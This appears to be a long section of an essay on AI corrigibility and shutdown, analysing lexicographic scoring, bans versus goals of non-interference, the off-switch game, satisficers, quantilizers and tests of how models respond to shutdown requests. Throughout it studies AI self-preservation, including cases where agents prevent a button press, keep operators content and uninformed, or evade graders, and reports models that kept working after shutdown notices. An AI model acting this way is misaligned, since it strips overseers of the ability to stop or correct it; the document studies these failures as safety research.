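The combination that Nayebi calls lexicographic is a weighted sum with finite weights. If *B* is 1 and the caution score is always 0 or −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all the conditions. The sum can behave as if it were lexicographic because the task reward is bounded. Replacing an unapproved action with a request for approval raises the deference score by 2, which adds 14 points to the total. The resulting changes in truthfulness, caution and task reward can subtract at most 8, 3 and 2 points, or 13 in all.

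That comparison is central to the first theorem. In a single-round game, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids needless side effects. Within those limits, it does as well as it can on the task. In a workshop version, Nayebi calls this the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The proof is sound on its assumptions, but the result is less surprising than that description suggests, because the agent waits when the top score directly rewards waiting. Giving a real agent these scores remains to be done.

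A second theorem allows for mistakes in learning them. With the weights above, if the agent plans perfectly and its learned total is never off by more than 0.0025, it has at most about a 2.3 percent chance of acting without approval, lying or causing needless side effects. But the theorem assumes that this error limit holds in every possible situation. Thornley's doubt about scope applies to that assumption, because the learned score may be badly wrong for a method of interference that the training data left out. Nayebi accepts that data coverage and generalization are the remaining challenge.

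### The guarantee over many rounds

A third theorem covers many rounds, but only for very impatient agents. The proof compares what the agent gains by behaving well now with the most that its choice could affect later. Later rounds count for less if the discount factor γ is low. Nayebi puts the limit on γ at one third in the best case, and the ranking of the weights implies a lower one. The theorem requires

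margin for caution > 2 × (sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by *B*) × γ/(1 − γ)

The margin for caution is at most the fourth weight. Each of the first three weights is larger than the fourth, so the sum is more than four times the fourth weight. The inequality can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, γ must be below 1/41.

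An agent will give up 50 facts now for 101 later only if its discount factor γ is at least about 0.5, so the guarantee covers only agents too impatient to make that trade. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is higher. But using the same cap in every round shrinks the immediate gain from behaving well along with the later effects, so the proof still fails once γ reaches one half.

Giving deference priority within each round doesn't guarantee its priority over a patient agent's lifetime. Suppose the agent earns the deference score in every round that it runs and nothing after shutdown, and its operators are about to turn it off. One unapproved action now would stop them from ever doing so. That action lowers this round's deference score by 2, but the agent can then earn 1 in every later round. Counting only deference, it gains by disobeying whenever the discount factor γ is above two thirds.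 Developers could fix this by giving the agent the same score after shutdown.

The design has practical drawbacks too. The agent asks for approval of every action, which heavily burdens people supervising software that takes thousands of actions an hour. If they approve everything without looking, the agent can defer perfectly and still do harm, as Nayebi proves with a simple case. The switch score also penalizes changes in both directions so, taken literally, it deducts points from an agent that finds the switch broken and repairs it.

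Nayebi requires any helpers the agent creates to inherit the five scores, but an attacker could still replace those scores. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. It is feasible, however, to check an altered agent's behavior over a limited number of steps.

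### A ban on interfering, or a goal of less interference

"Never interfere with the button" can mean two things. As a ban, it limits what the agent may do itself, now. Philosophers call this a side constraint. As a goal, it tells the agent to bring about as little interference as possible, whoever does it and whenever it happens. Giving either one lexical priority produces an agent that chooses Leave in the fact-finding case, but the two agents soon differ:

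| Situation | Agent with the ban | Agent with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger is about to cut the button's wire | Need not do anything | Stops the stranger |
| Jamming its own button would stop three other agents from jamming theirs | Refuses | Jams it |
| The operators want to give the button to someone the agent thinks careless | Lets them | Has a reason to stop them |
| The operators want to retrain the agent in a way that would remove its aversion | Lets them | Has a reason to resist |

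The goal of minimizing interference is much more dangerous. People are always a possible source of interference, so an agent with this goal has a reason to watch them and keep them away from the button. If the goal had lexical priority, the agent would do these things however much they set back its other goals. Anyone who could credibly threaten to damage the button could make the agent do almost anything.

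The last row applies even to a goal that covers only the agent's own conduct over its lifetime. If the agent expects to interfere ten times after retraining, it can reduce the total by interfering once now. A ban avoids this because it applies to the present choice. An agent that will break the ban tomorrow is still forbidden to break it today to prevent that.

The ban protects very little. The agent has no reason to reconnect a loose wire, or to care whether a helper it builds for some innocent purpose resists shutdown. Developers can extend the ban to hiring or building others in order to interfere, but they then have to define when an agent acts in order to interfere. They could also add a modest, finite reward for upkeep, ranked below the ban. This seems better than giving upkeep top priority, because with a finite reward the agent would fix the wire but wouldn't do everything possible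 to guard it.

In an interview with Wilbin, Max Harms proposes avoiding a ranking of goals by training a model to defer to human control as its only objective, without adding harmlessness or moral values as goals. He says others have tended to treat deference as a constraint on other goals. With a single objective, nothing competes with deference, so developers don't have to decide how strongly to weight it. But the agent would then actively pursue deference, and developers would have to define it so that the agent didn't end up controlling people in order to protect their control over it.

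### One in a million

An absolute ban is easy to apply when the agent knows which actions break it. But suppose the fact-finder can open an archive of 100 facts using a program that has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling the button. If minimizing that chance has lexical priority, the agent gives up all 100 facts. If disabling the button instead carries a finite penalty of 4,000 facts, the agent treats the risk as a loss of 0.004 facts and opens the archive.

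Nearly everything a real agent does carries some such risk, and no two actions carry exactly the same risk, so the agent almost never reaches a tie that would let it consider how many facts each action finds. Between a plan that finds 150 facts with a risk of 1.01 in a million and a plan that finds nothing with a risk of 1 in a million, it chooses the plan that finds nothing, so it would meet the second requirement by giving up the third.

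Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives lexical priority to not killing may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They think shutdown is more tractable, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for what follows. For example, an autopilot can safely shut down when a qualified pilot can take over. This argument is convincing for an agent that has just received an instruction, but less so for the ban on interference, which applies to everything the agent does before it receives one.

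Developers could limit the ban to deliberate attempts, so that accidents don't count. This removes the risk in the archive case. But the agent may be uncertain about what counts as an attempt. For example, it might report good progress partly because that is true and partly because operators leave productive agents running. If it gives any weight to the possibility that this is an attempt to prevent a press, it has the same problem.

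Another remedy is to have the agent ignore small risks of disabling the button, but every way of choosing which risks to ignore brings back trade-offs or causes other problems. An agent that ignores any risk below one in a million will accept a risk of 0.9 in a million for a single fact, yet refuse a risk of 1.1 in a million for a billion facts. It can also divide a risky plan into small steps and ignore the risk of each one. A million steps, each with a risk of 0.9 in a million, add up to a 59 percent chance of disabling the button.

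Applying the limit to a whole run prevents this, but gives the agent a fixed amount of risk to trade for facts. The agent would take risks where it found the most facts. Once it reached the limit, it would refuse every further action that carried any risk.

A third version treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than one in a million. This makes the agent's preferences go round in a circle:

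| Plan | Risk, in millionths | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0.9 | 101 |
| C | 1.8 | 102 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the risks count as equal and the preferred plan finds one more fact. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by more than the limit. These preferences violate Transitivity, and the plan the agent ends up with depends on the order in which it compares them.

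Finite weights give more sensible results here, although in Nayebi's version they don't entirely remove the difficulty. How large the caution weight must be depends on the smallest change in the caution score that the agent must never accept for the sake of the task. If it must refuse a change as small as one in a million, the caution weight has to be more than two million times as large as the task weight when *B* is 1. Developers have to decide when an agent should refuse even tiny risks and when it should weigh them reasonably against the task.

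### An agent that listens to the request

All these designs add an aversion on purpose. Thorstad's objection about shutdown requests implies that an agent may not need one, because the agent may learn from or respect a request.

An agent that at first thinks danger unlikely can still come to prefer shutdown by learning from the request. Suppose the fact-finder also cares about damage. It thinks there is a 1 percent chance that running on will do harm as bad as losing 1,000 facts, so the 100 facts still to come are worth 90 to it. It also believes that people request shutdown nine times in ten when there is danger and one time in 50 when there isn't. After a request, its estimate of the danger rises to about 31 percent. Running on is now worth about −210, so the agent would rather be off.

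But it doesn't intrinsically care whether it interfered, so the First Theorem still applies to it, and it will now choose Cause.

An agent that respects the request breaks the sixth condition, and its ordinary concern for what people want serves the same purpose as a trained aversion. Thorstad says that developers need to train a specific aversion only if agents would otherwise tend to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop, and that Thornley hasn't shown that they would. It may be hard to build an agent that always does what we want, but an agent that sometimes doesn't can still care enough to stop when somebody urgently warns it.

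Respect is still an aversion, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. An agent that dislikes defying its operators as much as losing 20 facts still chooses Prevent when it gains 30 by doing so. Respect for requests people have already made also leaves the agent free to keep them from making one. To keep the fact-finder from interfering before anyone presses the button, its respect has to extend to what people would ask for if they knew what it knew.

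### The off-switch game

The idea that an agent can learn from being switched off comes from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The robot's only goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, which the human knows but the robot is unsure of. If the robot lets the human decide, it benefits from that knowledge.

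Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the human would like it and −150 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of acting immediately and of deferring.

| Chance that the human would like the plan | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 70 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 90 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 97.5 | 99 | 78.9 |

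For a robot, deferring to a human who never errs is always at least as good as acting on its own. If it defers, it carries out the plan when the plan is good and stops when the plan is bad, which is the best it can do. The switch gives the robot access to what the human knows, so the robot has no reason to disable it, even without an aversion to interfering.

But real people make mistakes, so the result depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the human errs one time in five, the robot defers only when it gives the plan less than about an 86 percent chance of being good. Above that, it expects to do better by overriding the human. Benavoli and colleagues find the same pattern in a version where the robot learns from examples of the human's choices. A robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a fallible human, but an uncertain robot sometimes does.

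A serious objection to relying on the game for safety is that a more capable agent will usually be more certain about what people want, so its reason to defer weakens as it improves. The agent may also be certain but wrong, in which case it sees the least reason to leave the switch alone when people most need it.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that common training methods make human judgment look less reliable than it is. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who values both kindness and accuracy may then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A model that treats these reversals as errors underestimates the person's judgment, and so has less reason to defer to it. They propose letting people say when they can't compare two answers, which is an easy change and seems worthwhile even apart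 from its effect on shutdown.

Nayebi reports a result by Garber and colleagues that when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail when the human and the robot hold different beliefs.

The most important objection for the shutdown theorems is that the game assumes a robot whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. The plain fact-finder wants facts and isn't uncertain about what they are worth to it, so it learns nothing about their worth from a request to stop. Developers who could reliably give an agent the robot's goal would already have solved most of the problem that the button is meant to guard against. Thorstad makes the weaker assumption that the agent cares about people at least a little, since even such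 an agent may learn enough from a warning of catastrophe to stop.

### Would training produce respect for requests?

There are good reasons to expect language models to have some respect for shutdown requests. Developers reward them for following instructions, and a request to shut down is an instruction. They have also read a great deal about what people regard as manipulation, threats and sabotage. This somewhat weakens Thornley's worry that an agent will learn a list of specific aversions because the concept of interference is complicated. A concept that is complicated to define may be easy to learn for a model that already uses it. If training penalizes blocking a button and hiding a log file, a model that represents both as ways of evading oversight might well learn to avoid other ways of evading it too. But it might instead learn the two aversions separately, and understanding what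 people count as interference doesn't guarantee caring about it.

The reasons for doubt are that an agent's respect for requests may be too weak, and that ordinary training on tasks may work against it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives the example of a pill that would make you want to commit murder. You would refuse it, because you would judge what you'd do afterward by your present values. Likewise, most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches you off or changes the goal. Thorstad can grant that an agent with strong goals of its own therefore has a reason to resist, but the argument doesn't show that its respect for requests will be too weak to outweigh that reason. Harms adds that, in practice, training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources, even when developers design them to pursue human goals.

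The effect on the fact-finder depends on what its graders notice. Suppose they subtract 100 points whenever they catch it interfering. If they catch half of its attempts, the average penalty is 50 and training favors Leave, but if they catch only one in five, the average is 20 and training favors Prevent. The graders will tend to miss subtler methods, so the same training could strengthen the agent's aversion to jamming the button while rewarding it for managing its operators' opinions.

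Training is also unlikely to produce an absolute priority. A reward is a single finite number, and a network learns trade-offs within the range it has seen. It might put shutdown requests above everything in that range but have no settled preference when the stakes are much larger. For a stronger guarantee, developers would have to enforce the ban on interference outside the network, for example with a separate program that blocks forbidden actions. That program would need a definition of interference, and the agent might learn to work around it.

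Thorstad is probably right that training will often produce agents that stop when someone clearly and urgently asks them to. Tests on current models partly support this, though a few of those models often kept working after a shutdown notice. His argument is much weaker for agents that can anticipate a request and prevent it. He agrees that giving models ample experience of shutdown requests in training would improve safety, but this is a form of the special training that his argument was supposed to make unnecessary. That experience would be most useful if it included cases where the agent could avoid a request by keeping its operators content and uninformed, and had a lot to gain by doing so.

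## Agents that do not maximize

The escapes so far mostly change what the agent prefers and assume that it acts on its preferences. Developers could instead leave the preferences alone and change how the agent chooses. This gives up the unlisted assumption in Thornley's theorems, that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another available one.

An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can still be subject to the shutdown theorems. For example, a cautious fact-finder might square the chance of the better outcome before weighing it, which expected utility theory forbids. It then values Leave at 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 75 facts and Prevent at 40 + 0.81 × 100 = 121, so it always chooses Prevent. This kind of caution doesn't exempt it from the Second and Third Theorems either. Occasional mistakes don't help much, because an agent that takes its preferred action 99 times in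 100 will interfere almost as often as one that always takes it.

To escape the theorems by not maximizing, an agent has to choose worse options regularly, and even that may achieve little. A Boltzmann agent, a common model of imperfect choice, picks each action with probability proportional to exp(expected utility / T), where a higher temperature T makes its choices more random.

| Temperature T | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
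|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.8% | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| 30 | 25.6% | 69.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 95.2% | 0.03% |

Under Thornley's behavioral definition, this agent has no preferences, because it sometimes chooses each option. The theorems therefore imply nothing about it, but it still interferes most of the time. A POST-agent also chooses at random, but only between lives of different lengths.

### Settling for enough

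A satisficer, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, model it as an agent that picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a target. If the fact-finder's target is 95 facts, Leave (worth 100) and Prevent (worth 130) both pass, so the agent interferes half the time. At a target of 40, Cause passes too, and the agent interferes two times in three. At 120, only Prevent passes. No target selects only Leave, because Prevent reaches every target that Leave does.

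A tie-breaking rule would help in the original case. If the agent disliked interfering even slightly and used that dislike only to choose among options that pass, it would choose Leave. But Leave passes only while the chance of a press is at most 0.55. If the operators become more likely than that to press the button, Leave falls below 95 and only Prevent still passes, so the agent would interfere.

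On the behavioral definition, the satisficer doesn't choose options it disprefers. It always takes a sure 150 facts over a sure 50, but it will accept either a 0.5 or a 0.9 chance of the 150, since both lotteries reach the target. This violates Better Chances, so the agent loses some usefulness too.

Armstrong has also pointed out that a satisficer may build a maximizer or turn itself into one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the same concern. Suppose the fact-finder can give up 5 facts to start a program that collects as many facts as possible and will block the button to do so. The expected total is 125, which is above 95, so the plan passes. Nothing in the satisficer's rule counts against it. For an agent unsure whether its own plans will reach the target, handing the job to a maximizer may be the easiest way to pass.

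Training a satisficer is also awkward, because developers observe the total in each run, not the expected total. If they give full reward for any run with at least 95 facts and none otherwise, Leave earns the reward half the time and Prevent earns it nine times in ten. An agent trained on this reward learns to prevent the press, even though facts beyond the 95th are worth nothing to it.

### Choosing from the best tenth

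Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from behavior that people already trust. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one taken from a set of human demonstrations. The agent ranks the actions by its own goal, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability, and samples from those (Carey 2019, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*). A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the best tenth. At *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer among the actions the base distribution contains.

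Suppose the base for the fact-finding case gives Leave a probability of 0.98 and Prevent and Cause 0.01 each. Prevent ranks highest, so all of its 0.01 falls in the top tenth, and Leave fills the other 0.09. Dividing both by 0.1 gives a 10 percent chance of Prevent and a 90 percent chance of Leave.

| *q* | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99.8 |
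| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 100.6 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 103 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 115 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 130 |

The bound on harm comes from the division by *q*. For every action *a*,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

where D is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. Multiply both sides by the harm that *a* does, add up over all actions, and the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base's, provided that harm is never negative. For a 0.1-quantilizer the factor is ten, as MIRI notes. If preventing a press does 1,000 units of harm and nothing else does any, the base causes 10 units on average and the quantilizer 100, so in this example the bound is exact.

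This has two advantages over a trained aversion. Developers don't have to say which actions count as interference, because the factor covers harms that nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. The pick is very likely to be safe. The bound also doesn't depend on the stakes. With 10,000 facts to come, the quantilizer still picks Prevent 10 percent of the time, while a finite penalty would have to grow by thousands.

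The guarantee is weaker when the considerations left out of the agent's goal can be good as well as bad. In Carey's version, the demonstrations lose at most *k* on those considerations on average, and no single action can gain more than *c* on them. The quantilizer then loses at most *k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* on average, which is 10*k* + 9*c* for *q* = 0.1. Without an upper limit *c*, there is no guarantee, and the safest policy is simply to imitate the demonstrations.

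Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In a pinball game, the agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them by the designer's real standard. Compared with imitating the demonstrations, though, a quantilizer was clearly better in only one task and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments were small, and none involved a shutdown button.

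The same factor of ten limits how often the agent finds good ideas. If people hit on a brilliant plan once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most once in 1,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimization because it restricts planning and execution uniformly and significantly reduces performance, so the added safety is unlikely to justify the loss. This seems right for agents meant to make discoveries, but the loss may be tolerable for routine work that people already do well.

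### Where the base comes from

The bound's usefulness depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Multiplying a 1 percent chance of interference by ten gives a 10 percent chance, which is bad but limited. If Prevent had a probability of 8 percent under the base distribution, the quantilizer would choose it 80 percent of the time, and above 10 percent it would always choose it.

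Human demonstrations are a natural source for a quantilizer's base distribution, but people don't have shutdown buttons, so developers would have to guess which human behavior is comparable. People often protect their projects from interruption, frequently with good reason. The quantilizer also never takes an action that no one has demonstrated, which is safe but rules out anything people can't already do.

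*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests using a language model as the base. Developers prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task, draw several answers and use the best. The post's author concedes that the model might instead describe someone who is less good than they think. Drawing more answers makes the agent more capable but less safe. If one answer in 100 involves stopping someone from pressing the shutdown button, the best of 10 will do so 9.6 percent of the time, and the best of 100 will do so 63 percent of the time.

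Current models vary in how well they would serve as the base for a quantilizer. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and observed how seven models continued. On one set of computing tasks, the open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied. Disobeying a shutdown request is a different failure from preventing one, but the same calculation applies to both. If carrying on with the task scored highest, a 0.1-quantilizer built on Qwen's behavior would carry on every time, because it samples only from the top 10 percent of that behavior.

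### One choice after another

A bound on the risk of one choice is a weak guarantee over many choices. In 20 independent choices like the fact-finding case, an agent that followed the base distribution would prevent a press at least once with probability 0.18. The 0.1-quantilizer would do so with probability 0.88. The relative risk grows faster for plans that need several unusual steps. If a dangerous plan takes three actions that each have a one-in-1,000 chance under the base distribution, an agent that imitates the base would complete the plan once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer can make each action ten times as likely, which makes the whole plan 1,000 times as likely.

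Developers could instead apply the method to whole runs, ranking complete courses of action and choosing from the best tenth. A plan's probability can then be at most ten times its base probability, regardless of the number of steps in the run. This works well against plans that are extremely rare in the base distribution, but not against common ones. If the base probability is 0.18, the limit is 1.8, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds one. The method also requires a base distribution over entire runs, and nobody has demonstrations of everything a capable agent might do in a month.

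*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, another forum post, extends quantilization to a sequence of decisions and shows that finding the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The result assumes that the costs of the decisions are independent. Interference with the shutdown button fits this assumption badly, because blocking the button once makes every later mistake harder to correct.

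### Habits, rules and roles

Satisficers and quantilizers still rank actions by their consequences, but a trained system might not. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument that the threat of money pumps will make advanced AI act like an expected-utility maximizer, and he concludes that it fails. Thorstad (2026) cites Bales in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents have and optimize goals at all. One gap in the money-pump argument is that an agent loses money only on trades that somebody offers it, so it can have badly disordered preferences about situations it never meets without losing anything.

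Gunter and colleagues treat a language model as a fixed rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, with no goal or reward function. A small change to the input can change the output only so much, so if the model shuts down with high probability in testing, they can bound how quickly that probability falls as the inputs change. This suits a model whose deployment closely resembles its tests. The bound would help little in the case people worry about most, where the model gets a new opportunity to disable its shutdown button, because that is not a small change of input.

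A fact-finder might leave its shutdown button alone because that is what a research assistant does. It never compares 130 with 100, so raising the stakes gives it no more reason to interfere. It resembles an agent with a side constraint, except that nobody has stated the constraint and its limits are unknown. Where the role gives no guidance, the agent falls back on another habit, possibly that of finishing the job.

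Some evidence fits the view that current models do not maximize. A model that only maximized task completion would treat all orders to stop alike, but the models that Biyani and colleagues tested were sensitive to the wording. In recorded conversations with software developers, they failed to comply with 2.7 percent of plain requests to stop and only 0.3 percent of notices that the task had been cancelled. When the researchers hid a fake shutdown order in a file that the agent read during its work, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, whereas a determined maximizer would have ignored the order. Thorstad also reports that in a follow-up to the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models stopped resisting altogether when researchers told them how to shut themselves down. Apparently they had resisted because their instructions were unclear.

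An agent that does not maximize can still be unsafe. It may interfere with shutdown because it has slipped into the role of a character fighting for its life, and the blackmail experiment described earlier can be interpreted this way. Developers also can't predict an agent's behavior in untested situations as well from its habits as they could from a known goal. With a plain maximizer, they can at least calculate when it will choose Prevent.

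### Counting goals

Turner and Tadepalli argue that failing to maximize gives less protection than one might hope. They imagine the video-game character Pac-Man choosing among three final outcomes. He can die at once to a ghost, or he can stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in each of the six possible orders, and compare how various rules behave:

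| Rule | Orders in which survival is likelier | Equally likely | Orders in which death is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimize utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann choice | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice with a target of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go to the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

More assignments of utility favor survival than death because survival leads to two outcomes and death to only one. Whenever a maximizer chooses the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes it choose to live. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable when swaps like these redirect its choice. If every assignment that favors the smaller set of outcomes has *n* distinct rearrangements that favor the larger one, then at least *n* times as many rearrangements favor the larger set as the smaller. They prove that this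 bound holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller.

Quantilizers meet the retargetability condition when the base distribution is uniform. The proof doesn't cover a base distribution that assigns Leave a 98 percent probability, so a trusted base distribution could break the pattern. An agent that always goes to the ghost also breaks the pattern, but it can't do anything else. A useful agent would have to be retargetable for its tasks but not for its shutdown button, so something other than expected results must determine how it treats the button.

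### What the counting establishes

Thorstad's criticisms target an earlier theorem about optimal agents by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of them to carry over. One criticism is that a result about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. This criticism matters for arguments about existential risk, but much less for the second requirement, which forbids avoiding shutdown whatever the motive.

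His other two objections are more fundamental. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more outcomes than staying active does, so by the same counting, most goals favor going there. If that is right, designers have an easy fix for resistance to shutdown. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as equivalent, then the number of states was never a good guide to behavior.

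He also objects that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The numbers could be swapped, but that doesn't show he might easily have turned out a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates more rearrangements that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Predicting an agent's behavior from the count also requires knowing which values training tends to produce.

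These objections show that the theorem should not be read as a forecast. Turner and Tadepalli have a partial answer, since their result concerns the training procedure as well as the finished agent, and developers do use the same procedure for many different tasks. But developers choose tasks that people want done, and can reward stopping on request in all of them, so their choices are nothing like a random shuffle of utilities. The theorem still supports a narrower conclusion, that merely replacing a maximizer with a satisficer or a noisy chooser gives no reason to expect the agent to accept shutdown.

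### What reward does to habits

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that rarely rewards the player. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never gets out of the first room, so rewarding different treasures beyond that room can't change where the agent ends up. Go-Explore, a later method, explores the game thoroughly and can learn to fetch whatever its designers reward. An agent that is too weak to interfere with its shutdown looks the same as one that has no inclination to, but training for capability removes the safety that comes from weakness.

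Reinforcement learning can have this effect without creating an inner maximizer. It makes actions that earn more reward more frequent, whatever process produces them. Suppose a model begins with the base distribution above and its developers reward it for the total number of facts. It tries Prevent in about one run in 100 and earns 130 on average instead of 100, so training makes it slightly more likely to choose Prevent again. The model develops a habit of interfering, which people could not distinguish from a maximizer's choice by looking at this case alone.

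Some developers add a penalty for straying from the original model, which works like a soft quantilizer. The best policy under the usual form of this penalty chooses each action with a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β equal to 30 facts, Prevent rises from 1 percent to only 2.7 percent. With 1,000 facts still to come, the same penalty lets it rise to 99.98 percent. A quantilizer's factor of ten would hold in both cases, so the two methods differ most when the stakes are high.

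It is less certain whether long tasks make a model maximize more generally. If a model can never affect its shutdown button in training, training never rewards interfering with it, and the model may learn only to persist. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the seven models together failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of requests, depending on the set of tasks. Models that put finishing above everything else would have failed far more often. On one set, the rate rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a task to 1.2 percent near the end, and some models gave being nearly finished as their reason. On another, the rate peaked in the middle and then fell. The tests don't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show what caused either pattern.

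Training most likely pushes agents toward maximizing in the situations it covers, though it is uncertain how far the resulting habits extend beyond them. Longer tasks strengthen this push because they contain more moments when staying on increases reward. Rewarding agents for stopping when asked would counteract part of this push, but if an agent escapes the theorems only because it does not try very hard, nothing prevents training from making it try harder.

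A quantilizer that runs as a separate program around a fixed model is better protected, because reward never reaches the selection rule. It loses this protection if developers train the model on the answers the program selects, which is a common way to improve a model. Selecting the best tenth once raises Prevent from 1 percent of answers to 10 percent. If the developers use those answers as the new base and select the best tenth again, every answer is Prevent.

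## Whether trained models meet the assumptions

No developer sets out to give a language model complete or transitive preferences, so only tests can show whether a model ends up with them. Researchers have asked models to choose between outcomes described in writing, and have told models mid-task to shut down.

### Fitting one scale to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome a score, with some random variation around it, and checked how well the scores predicted choices they had held back.

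Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of completeness. Preference cycles fell below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. A single scale also predicted more of the larger models' choices.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4 percent of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and subject.

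A forced choice doesn't let a model answer that it can't compare the options. This matters less under Thornley's behavioral definition, by which a model that picks the same option every time has a preference even if it would rather have abstained. Pairs where the model's answers vary are harder to interpret. An even split could reflect indifference, a preferential gap, or a habit of answering "A", which becomes an even split when researchers swap the order of the options. High predictive accuracy can also hide many such pairs. If one pair in nine were a toss-up and the scores predicted all the others, they would still be right 94.4 percent of the time.

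These surveys therefore support completeness for most stated choices but don't rule out some gaps. They show no sign of gaps as systematic as a POST-agent's, which would have to cover every pair of lives of different lengths.

### What happens when one option improves

Researchers have to improve one option and ask again to tell a gap from indifference. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) come close to this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passes on a ladder and an alternative if it chooses each better version over the alternative at least as often as any worse one.

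On average, models passed 59.5 percent of the time, although they picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3 percent of the time. Some models took the test both with and without reasoning at length before answering:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
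| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning usually helped, but greater size didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini both times, which counts against the simple claim that coherence grows with scale. However, the test is demanding, since a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean a dip at only about one step in 12. That is compatible with the good fit Mazeika and colleagues found.

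The failures also aren't evidence of preferential gaps. A model with a gap would pass, because it would choose the improving outcome about half the time at every step, and so would a model with a very strong preference, because it would choose the same way throughout. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1, which suggests strong preferences. They also set the models to always give their most likely answer, which would hide most random choice.

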